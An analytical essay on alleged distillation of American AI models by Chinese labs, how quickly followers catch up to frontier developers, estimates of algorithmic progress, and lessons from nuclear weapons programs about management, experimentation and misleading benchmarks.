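The figures cover different periods, and Alibaba's figure for May to July partly overlaps the one from June. Not every exchange was a training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers, and that Moonshot saved at least some of these for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

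Some of the accused companies also used Claude to grade other models' answers. A developer can use these grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the student model learns from the teacher's judgement of its work as well as from the teacher's own answers. OpenAI described a similar development to a US congressional committee in February. It wrote that Chinese developers had moved on from collecting reasoning to multi-stage methods that combine synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and preference training, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

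OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation on September 30, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. The campaign had begun on a smaller scale on July 1. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that requests intended to expose the models' hidden reasoning peaked at about 16,000 on July 24 and 25. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in the middle of July, so the requests at the peak could only have helped a later model.

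The U.S. National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the broadest accusation on September 8 in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They also say that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

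### Denials and counter-accusations

China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory groundless and a pretext for an American monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Moonshot declined to comment. A ministry spokesperson said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*.

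DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the charge when *Nature* published its paper on R1 in September 2025. It told the journal's referees that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model's training data included web pages, some of which contained text generated by other companies' models. Referees can't audit a company's training data, and the statement doesn't cover anything DeepSeek did in 2026. But the paper also describes a version of R1 that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without worked examples, which shows that copying was not the only way to develop that ability.

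US officials claimed that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had copied Anthropic's Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes outside experts who complained that the officials had offered no justification. It also quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who wrote that Fable 5 became public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Xian's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers. They don't rule out that Moonshot used those answers late in training, since Ai2 needed only about nine days for all of Olmo 3's post-training, though on a far smaller model. The dates also don't affect a separate accusation in Anthropic's September report, that Moonshot extracted reasoning from Anthropic's earlier Opus models.

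American developers do train on other companies' outputs. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model. This supports the ministry's point that the technique is common. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so Thinking Machines did not need fraudulent accounts to use the model.

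### Was distillation the core?

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy. This is weak evidence, because a large campaign shows that a company wanted the data, but not how much of its model's ability came from that data. Only the accused companies are in a position to measure this, by training the same model with and without the data.

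The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind, but distilling GPT-5 can't explain R1's original success.

The published counts don't settle the matter either. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, points out in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that the counts come from the companies making the accusations and that nobody has verified them independently. It adds that a narrowing gap in test scores doesn't prove distillation. By its approximate reading of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about 26 points in September 2023 and about three in January 2025. Much of that improvement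 probably came before the campaigns the agencies describe, although Chinese companies could have distilled American models earlier undetected.

Some evidence comes from people other than the accusers. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI* describes a study in which researchers gave Kimi K3 a small fragment of Claude's reasoning. K3's reasoning and answer then shifted clearly toward Claude's style and vocabulary, and K3 was far more likely than other open models to continue Claude's text. This suggests that K3's training data contained a lot of Claude's writing. The study doesn't show how Moonshot obtained the text or how much weaker K3 would have been without it.

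K3 also has features that Moonshot could not have gotten from a teacher model's answers. TecnoAndroid notes that Moonshot greatly reduced the memory K3 needs to keep track of a long text and spread the model's 896 specialized components across many chips. K3 may have learned how to approach a programming task from Claude's outputs, but those outputs don't contain a design for running a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

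The evidence is consistent with Anthropic's more modest claim in February that these companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but it does not show that distillation was the core of their work.

### What the student's developer still has to build

A student needs a good base model before it can learn much from a teacher, because pretraining requires so much text. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. That is a lot for post-training, but only about 1 percent of the 9 trillion tokens that Ai2 published for pretraining Olmo 3. Buying 9 trillion tokens of model output at $6 per million would cost $54 million, roughly 20 times the price of the chips that trained Olmo 3. Pretraining on ordinary text and using the teacher only for post-training is much cheaper. A developer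 that can't pretrain has to download somebody else's base model, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1 into Qwen.

A student trained on a teacher's answers may also never see how to recover from its own mistakes, a gap that developers fill with reinforcement learning. The teacher's text shows what to do in situations the teacher reached, but on a long task the student makes mistakes the teacher would not have made. If the student got each step right 98 percent of the time and couldn't correct its errors, it would finish a 50-step task only about 36 percent of the time (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). In reinforcement learning, the student attempts the whole task itself and learns from its score which of its actions worked.

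For this reason, the researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, thinks distillation can't fully explain how models learn to reason in many different settings. The developer still has to build the tasks, the automatic checks and the simulated computers in which the model trains. Cursor needed a strong engineering team to do this with Kimi. A teacher model can write some tasks and grade some attempts, and Anthropic says that Zhipu and Alibaba used Claude for this kind of work. But somebody still has to run the system and notice when the student model is exploiting a faulty check.

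Evaluation also becomes harder. The agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would give the distillers worse training data. The agencies say the accused companies already test the answers they collect for such tampering. A team that measured only how much data it gathered could train on thousands of spoiled examples and report success. If a developer's staff were as afraid to report bad news as Iraq's nuclear scientists were, the developer might not learn that its data was bad until after it had trained the model.

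The companies on the agencies' list seem to manage such things well. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba can all pretrain large models. These companies' success is therefore poor evidence that distillation would make up for poor management at another developer. It could give a badly run developer good examples at a low price and spare it some of the research behind them. Such a developer would have an easier job than Pakistan's engineers had with the blueprints they reportedly got from China, because it could download a base model and fine-tune it on the stronger model's answers.

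### Following and leading

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent drew a reassuring conclusion from the allegations. "The Chinese distil our models, and they can never get ahead of us," he said, according to National Herald. The mathematics partly supports him. The first loss reaches zero when the student gives the same probabilities as the teacher, so it doesn't reward the student for outperforming the teacher.

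Developers can get past this limit. Where they can check answers automatically, as in mathematics and programming, they can discard the teacher's wrong answers. If a teacher solves a problem in four attempts out of ten and the student trains only on those four solutions, the student may learn to solve it more reliably than the teacher. Developers can also combine the strengths of several teachers, or continue with reinforcement learning after distillation. So Bessent would be right about a company that only distilled, but the companies he had in mind also do their own research. Epoch AI thinks that catching up through distillation could make it easier for a follower to overtake the leader later with a discovery of its own.

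A follower also can't begin collecting a new model's answers until the leader offers that model to customers, and it then needs time to gather enough of them and train on them. Meanwhile, the leader may be working on its next model. The leader may also withhold its best model. Anthropic says that it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Withholding a model costs its developer sales, but it leaves distillers with a weaker model to learn from.

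## Is catching up easier than advancing the frontier?

Even a follower that never trains on the leader's answers has some advantages. Once one developer makes a breakthrough, others realize they can do it too, which Epoch AI calls a "four minute mile" effect. The follower's managers can then commit people and chips to a method they might otherwise have treated as a gamble. A follower that hears what the leader tried and dropped can also skip some dead ends. And because it trains its model later, it needs less compute to get the same result.

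A known goal also makes failure harder to hide. Iraq's nuclear scientists could promise Saddam Hussein a major breakthrough without saying what it would be. If an AI team promises to match a model that is already on sale, its director can give both models the same questions and compare the answers.

### Copying o1 and AlphaFold 2

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first model that wrote out long reasoning before it answered. DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and, in a guess it calls speculative, that o1 took ten times as many. R1 was close behind o1 on at least some tests, and several other developers also released reasoning models within months.

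Open-weight developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4, which Meta eventually did with Llama 3 405B. Meta probably took longer than DeepSeek partly because it had to carry out a very large pretraining run, whereas DeepSeek already had a strong base model, V3, and mainly needed a new kind of post-training. Followers may therefore be able to copy a new method faster than a larger scale, though this inference rests on only two cases.

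AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is an example from outside language models. Epoch AI reports that a small team of academics came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. So a follower doesn't always need a large organization. But success stories like this don't show how many other teams tried and failed.

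### How far behind are the followers?

Most measures of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI did this with its capabilities index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's.

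In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as a February model from Anthropic on 70 short tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it was closer to an Anthropic model from the previous November. One of these simulations is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

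More recent figures are slightly higher. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

| Measure | Period or date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber tasks | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
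| AISI, cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The tests differ, so the table doesn't show that the gap widened during 2026, but it does suggest that four months is near the low end. Public tests may overstate how capable open models are, because their developers seem to tune them more aggressively to those tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, which hides part of their lead.

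A short lag can leave a large gap in ability. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months. By then, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 60 on the same index, against 51 for GLM-5.2. British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

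### The arithmetic of waiting

A follower short of chips can wait for training to become cheaper. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls k-fold each year. If the leader used an amount F, then after t years the same capability takes F/k^t. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can afford it when k^t = 10, which gives

t = ln 10 / ln k

At k = 3, for example, t is 2.303/1.099, or about 2.1 years.

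The follower will probably also buy more chips while it waits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If the follower's compute grows as fast, its wait becomes ln 10 / (ln k + ln 5). Estimates of k run from about 3 to 60 (*The Closing Window*, 2026).

| k | Wait if the follower's compute stays the same | Wait if it grows fivefold a year |
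|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 10 months |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 8 months |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 6 months |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 5 months |

These waits are the time a follower needs to match the leader's current model. If the leader's compute also grows fivefold a year and the leader benefits from the same savings, the follower reaches each new level after the same delay and never catches up. A tenfold gap in compute can therefore persist for years while the lag stays at several months.

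The formula leaves out the time training takes. Epoch AI points out that a company that instantly understood a rival's new method would still need perhaps three months for its own training run. The formula also covers only the final run. A follower has to pay for experiments too, and nobody has shown that these get cheaper at the same rate.

### Why estimates of k differ

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, and his colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's finding that, across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with a margin of error from about 2 to 6. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two similar estimates: a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario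 Amodei, and a figure of about 3 based on the falling price of running open models.

The 2024 study left out post-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of ability. They combined 38 tests into one scale, placed 179 models on it, and assumed that

C = a × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, and b stands for the quality of its algorithms and data. The number a measures how much extra compute helps. To estimate it, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation used a single training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so

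k = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on a. k is 5 for the first Llama generation, 4 for the second and 20 for the third. The third value is higher because extra compute appeared to help those models less, so the formula assigns more of the progress to better software. Ho and colleagues don't know why the third generation differs. Their full range for k is 1 to 50.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It uses a more direct method. For each of several levels of ability, it finds the least compute that any developer had used to reach that level by a given date, then fits a line through those points. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year across the levels, and by about 60-fold a year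 in an average weighted toward the levels with the best data. After considering other research, the author estimates a rate of 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies measure different things. Ho and colleagues wanted to know how fast algorithms and data improve, so they left out distilled models. MIRI wanted to know how few resources a latecomer needs to reach a known level. That is the relevant question for a latecomer, who can use distillation or any other shortcut.

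But MIRI's method is fragile. The rates for individual levels run from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, and because the model that used the least compute sets each line, underestimating one model's compute can distort the result. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, were driving the findings. When the author removed both, the weighted average fell only to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the figures too high, because later models are more closely tuned to the tests and use more compute when they answer. The critic did agree that 3-fold a year was too low for catching up, and forecast that the compute needed to match one of DeepSeek's models would fall roughly 13-fold over the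 following year.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with a likely range of 2 to 50. At a factor of 10, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the same capability a year later. Across the likely range, the wait varies from seven months to more than three years, so this calculation is better for showing what the wait depends on than for predicting its length.

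### Does a tenfold gap close?

Epoch AI doubts that followers can make up for having a tenth of the compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. To close such a gap, followers would have to improve their efficiency much faster than the leader does, but most improvements are available to both. Leaders read academic papers and can study open-weight models. They also hire researchers from poorer organizations, though they lose some to them too.

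Leaders have further advantages in research. Testing whether a method works at large scale takes a lot of compute, and some methods save more compute in larger runs. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer with an older design for language models. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient when trained with 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. Both runs were tiny by current standards, so the figures may not carry over to frontier models. If the pattern does, a follower that copies a method exactly but trains with less compute will gain less from it than the leader did.

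*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation for this pattern. Because developers kept increasing their compute, they may have found methods that suit large runs. With less compute, they might have found methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent. A shortage of chips can also make a follower more willing to try risky ideas that would save compute, since it loses less than the leader would if a run fails.

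Epoch AI doesn't expect distillation to close the gap either, and it notes that Tang Jie, who leads Zhipu, said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Tang knows first-hand how far behind his company is, though a chief executive who wants more chips or money also has reason to say so. By August 2026, views had become more favourable to the followers. That month, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Both views could be right, since a follower can become good enough for much of the market while the leader pulls further ahead.

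### Why were the bomb's followers slow?

Later nuclear weapons programs also had a known goal and more published physics, but by Hymans's count the successful ones took about ten years longer on average than the early programs.

Part of the explanation is fissile material, which published physics did little to help them produce. The nuclear record contains no evidence that producing it became several times cheaper every year, as training a given model does. A state that delayed its program by two years still had to build an enrichment plant or a reactor, whereas an AI developer that waits two years may be able to train the same model on a tenth of the chips.

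The other part is that different organizations were trying. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China were all followers, and none was as fast as the United States, so following was not especially easy even for them. But they all finished within nine years. The long delays and failures came mostly among later programs.

Measures of AI's lag leave out failures of that kind. Epoch AI looks at the best open-weight model on each day, and AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro because they were candidates to be the best. The same method applied to the bomb would have recorded the Soviet Union's four-year lag behind the United States and omitted Libya's 33 wasted years.

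In 2026 the top open-weight models on Epoch AI's index came from Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, all of which can pretrain large models. DeepSeek is the clearest example of an able follower. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* credits it with three technical improvements that helped it build V3, the best open base model at the time, with a tenth of the compute Meta had used for Llama 3. A company that can do this is held back mainly by its supply of chips. DeepSeek's speed is good evidence that able organizations can follow quickly, but weak evidence that following is easy.

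Estimates of k have the same bias. MIRI's lines run through the most efficient model at each level, so they show how quickly the best followers learn to save compute. The 2024 study assumed that every developer had equally good software at any given time, which Epoch AI now calls "clearly false". Epoch AI's own figures suggest how much developers can differ. It speculatively estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with nearly eight times as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later. Grok 4 scored 147 on the capabilities index and GPT-5 scored 150. The margins of error overlap, but xAI evidently got no clear advantage from the extra compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 the following January, with about a hundredth of Grok 4's compute.

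A badly run developer would probably get some of these savings easily, through free software and better public data. It would be slower to adopt those that require its own experiments. Suppose it managed a k of 3 while the best followers managed 16. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it would wait 2.1 years instead of 0.8, so bad management would delay each generation of its models by about 15 months. That delay is far shorter than the ten extra years that states with weaker institutions needed to build a bomb, although the leader would release several new models in the meantime. A developer that adopted no improvements at all would have a k of 1 and could not catch up by waiting. It would have to buy more chips or download another developer's weights.

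## Do quick, cheap experiments make up for weak management?

A badly run developer makes more mistakes than a well-run one, but it may still succeed if it finds them quickly. Suppose a project must get ten technical decisions right. A good team gets each one right 90 percent of the time and a poor team 70 percent. If neither can test anything until the end, the good team succeeds about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10) and the poor one about 3 percent (0.7^10).

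If instead a quick trial exposes each wrong decision, so the team can try again, both teams will eventually succeed. The good one needs about 11 trials on average (10/0.9) and the poor one about 14 (10/0.7). Without quick trials, the good team was twelve times as likely to succeed. With them, the poor team succeeds too but takes up to 30 percent longer.

An organization that can't run quick, cheap experiments has to get its plans right before carrying them out. Its specialists must find the flaws in one another's plans, and somebody must judge which objections are serious, but badly run organizations do both poorly.

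### How often could bomb programs test?

Most countries with nuclear weapons have tested them rarely, or with long gaps at the start.

| Country | First test | Second test | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | July 1946 | 1,030 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | September 1951 | 715 |
| Britain | October 1952 | October 1953 | 45 |
| France | February 1960 | April 1960 | 210 |
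| China | October 1964 | May 1965 | 45 |
| India | May 1974 | May 1998 | 3 |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | May 1998 | 2 |
| North Korea | October 2006 | May 2009 | 6 |

These totals count explosions set off together as one test and exclude the two bombs dropped on Japan. The United States averaged about 22 tests a year until it stopped in 1992. India waited 24 years between its first and second tests, partly for political reasons.

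Most of these tests improved weapons that a country could already build. A country had to finish a device before it could test one, and none of the six abandoned programs on Hymans's list got that far, so a shortage of full tests can't explain why those programs failed.

Bomb programs also learned a lot from calculation and from tests without a nuclear yield. Measurements at Los Alamos ruled out one planned weapon more than a year before the first nuclear test. The Nth Country designers thought their design needed no test at all. Pakistan's scientists later said that the country carried out its first test without a nuclear yield in 1983, 15 years before its first nuclear explosion.

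Uranium enrichment also gave engineers frequent feedback, as when centrifuges broke in Iran and Iraq. But a failure could destroy an expensive part, and choosing the wrong enrichment method could waste years of construction. AI developers differ from bomb programs mainly in that many of their mistakes take little time or money to correct.

### A thousand checkpoints

Ai2's Tülu 3 project shows how low that cost can be in post-training. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) describes how the team trained base models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems and write code. Nathan Lambert, who helped lead the project, describes the team's working methods in *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, published by Interconnects.

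| Model size (parameters) | Share of experiments | Chips per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 80% or more | 8 or 32 | Under a day |
| 70 billion | About 19% | 32 or 64 | 2 to 3 days |
| 405 billion | A handful | 256 | Several days |

The team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints. Some were intermediate versions or competitors' models, but hundreds came from experimental runs. The project used 100 to 600 chips at a time for four to five months, which at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $0.6 million to $4.3 million. A typical run on the smallest model would cost at most about $1,500, even with 32 chips.

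At those prices, a team can afford to try ideas that fail. Lambert and colleagues tried a form of preference training that gives the model feedback on answers it has just generated. It made little or no difference on one mathematics test and lowered the score on another, so they dropped it.

Lambert thinks two to four focused engineers could apply the published method. The original project had more than 20 authors, and he estimates that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. His estimate is one practitioner's round number, but it suggests that a badly run developer might succeed at fine-tuning if it could keep four good engineers and leave them alone. Nie Rongzhen, by contrast, had to protect a far larger organization from Mao. Lambert adds that money still matters, and he doubts that a company with fewer than 500 H100 chips should try to build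 state-of-the-art models with more than 7 billion parameters.

Experiments on the largest Tülu model took much more compute, so the team could do little tuning. It mostly reused the recipe from the smaller models but changed the weights more gradually. It also ended reinforcement learning early for lack of compute. The model still averaged 80.7 on the team's tests, close to the 81.6 of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so what the team learned on the smaller models evidently carried over.

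### Forecasting a large run from small ones

Pretraining is harder to rehearse, because a full-size trial costs as much as the real run. Developers instead train small models and use a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of training data, to forecast the result of a large run. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the best-known version, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla:

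L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers train many small models with different values of N and D, then find the values of E, A, B, α and β that best fit the results.

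*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original analysis, puts α at 0.3478 and β at 0.3658. Using ten times the parameters therefore reduces the second term to about 45 percent of its value (10^−0.3478), and using ten times the data reduces the third to about 43 percent.

Suppose a model with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens, has a loss of 3.4. That is 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that the Chinchilla study found most efficient. Suppose also that the fitted formula assigns 1.8 of the loss to E and 0.8 to each of the other terms. For a model with 100 times the parameters and 100 times the data, the forecast is

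1.8 + 0.8 × 0.202 + 0.8 × 0.186 ≈ 2.11

The larger run needs 10,000 times as much compute as the smaller one, because compute grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. The team can therefore compare two designs on small models before it pays for a large one.

Such forecasts can be accurate. Marin registered a forecast of the final loss before training a 25-billion-parameter model, the largest in a set of open models from 2026. The forecast came within 0.2 percent and used a three-hundredth of the compute, according to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for another model in the set.

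But a team that can forecast a model's loss may not know what the model will be able to do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on how scores on particular tasks change as loss falls, and found that the scores closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39 percent of cases.

### When small runs mislead

The field has already made one large mistake with scaling laws. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI concluded that developers should increase a model's size much faster than its training data. As a result, early language models had too little training data, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026). The Chinchilla study found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. Later research traced the disagreement to choices of method that particularly affect small models, such as how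 to count parameters. OpenAI was one of the strongest AI developers at the time, so even capable organizations can misread small experiments.

Lourie and colleagues mostly blame tuning. Every training run depends on settings such as the learning rate, and small models are especially sensitive to them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 percent of the combinations of settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. With 4 or 16 combinations tried at each model size, the researchers couldn't find a reliable scaling law. The law became clear with 64 combinations and accurate with 256.

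A search like this is affordable because one run of a billion-parameter model costs as much as 1,024 runs of a 34-million-parameter model. But a manager who wants a quick answer may stop after trying a few combinations and pick the wrong design.

The forecasts also become less reliable for models much larger than the small ones. In the earlier example, another fit might have E at 1.6 and each of the other terms at 0.9. It would give the same 3.4 for the small model but about 1.95 for the large one, instead of 2.11. Using small models of several sizes helps narrow the range, but Lourie and colleagues found that estimates of E still varied widely from one sample of runs to another.

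The researchers tested their method on the question of where to put the layers that keep a transformer's internal numbers in a stable range, which the field took nearly three years to settle. They reached the accepted answer with experiments that cost about as much as a handful of billion-parameter runs. However, they already knew that answer, and one version of their forecast predicted that the other design would do better at sizes they had not tested. They had to weigh several kinds of evidence, and cheap experiments are supposed to reduce the need for that sort of judgement.

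Methods can also lose their advantage as models grow. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a paper on optimizers, warns that a method that helps a model with 100 million parameters may not help one with 7 billion. Optimizers are the rules that decide how each training step changes the weights. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 of them and found that many claims of faster training came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW, the standard optimizer. The best alternatives had a larger advantage in smaller models, but at 1.2 billion parameters they were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW.

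*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported a more favourable result. Three alternatives to AdamW stayed nearly 1.4 times as fast from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the researchers adjusted the settings correctly for each model size. With incorrect adjustments, the gain quickly disappeared. A team could therefore discard a good method after scaling its settings badly, or adopt a poor one after comparing it with a badly tuned rival. Neither study tested models near frontier size.

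Developers have few chances to correct such errors at full size. Interconnects explains that a developer makes only a few large pretraining runs a year, and that each improvement has to be ready for one of them. Post-training, by contrast, can be improved almost continuously. Pretraining is therefore closer to the bomb's long production steps, although engineers can watch the loss during a run and restart it, as Hugging Face did after two days.

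### Most of the compute goes to preparation

Each experiment may be cheap, but together they cost more than the final training runs, according to Epoch AI's estimates for each of three companies (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

| Company | Period | Spending on research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
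| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder went to experiments, artificially generated data, basic research and unreleased models, so it is an upper limit on the cost of experiments. The figures for the Chinese companies' total spending come from their stock market filings. OpenAI's figure is less certain because Epoch AI based it on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors before the year had ended, and had to guess how the company spread its research costs over time.

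Followers that skip the leader's dead ends should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Even MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent if the calculation leaves out the final runs for its video models, so Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

This spending limits how much cheap experiments can help a badly run developer. MiniMax spent about $109 million on everything except final runs. Managers who ordered pointless experiments, or let teams repeat one another's work as Hussein Kamel did in Iraq, would waste the largest part of the compute budget.

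### Scores that mislead

Cheap experiments help only if their results are true. AI developers mostly judge experiments by benchmarks, which are standard tests with automatic scoring. But a team can raise a benchmark score without making the model more useful.

The simplest way to get a misleadingly high test score is to train on the test questions, which can happen by accident when they appear in text collected from the internet. A team can also train on examples that closely resemble the test. Even an honest team can fool itself by running many experiments and keeping the best score. Suppose 100 versions of a model are equally good, and chance typically moves each score by one point up or down. The best of the 100 will probably score about 2.5 points above the average. This false gain grows as the team runs more trials.

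Lambert and colleagues guarded against this by setting aside a second group of tests and not looking at the results until they had finished developing the models. One of their development tests, IFEval, checks whether a model obeys 25 kinds of precise instruction, such as a limit on length. They wrote 52 new kinds for the second group. The smallest Tülu 3 model scored 82.4 on IFEval and 24.3 on the new instructions. Some of that drop may be because the new instructions were harder, and Meta's own version of the same model also fell, from 80.6 to 26.1.

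Within the project, adding one set of artificially generated examples raised an early version's IFEval score from 53.6 to 72.8, but its score on the new instructions went from 18.0 to 17.6. A team that looked only at IFEval would have recorded a 19-point gain in following instructions, even though the model had apparently learned little beyond the kinds of instruction in that test.

Scoring software can also produce misleading results. Tülu 3 models often wrote answers in a mathematical typesetting format that one test required, but on another test the format interfered with their reasoning and kept the software from finding their answers. Lambert and colleagues found these problems because they checked their own good results. If a manager pays bonuses for benchmark scores, staff have a reason not to check such results.

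### Results that never reach the top

Leaders may also never hear true results, or may ignore them. Lambert argues in Interconnects that large training organizations tend to develop politics and protect territory, although the people training the models are the ones who know what is working. He describes leaders who order a team to pursue a technical choice that its experiments don't support. Managers may also insist on including a colleague's work in the final model so that the colleague can claim a contribution, even if it makes the model worse. He thinks an organization can do a lot of useful small-scale research and still be unable to combine it into a leading model.

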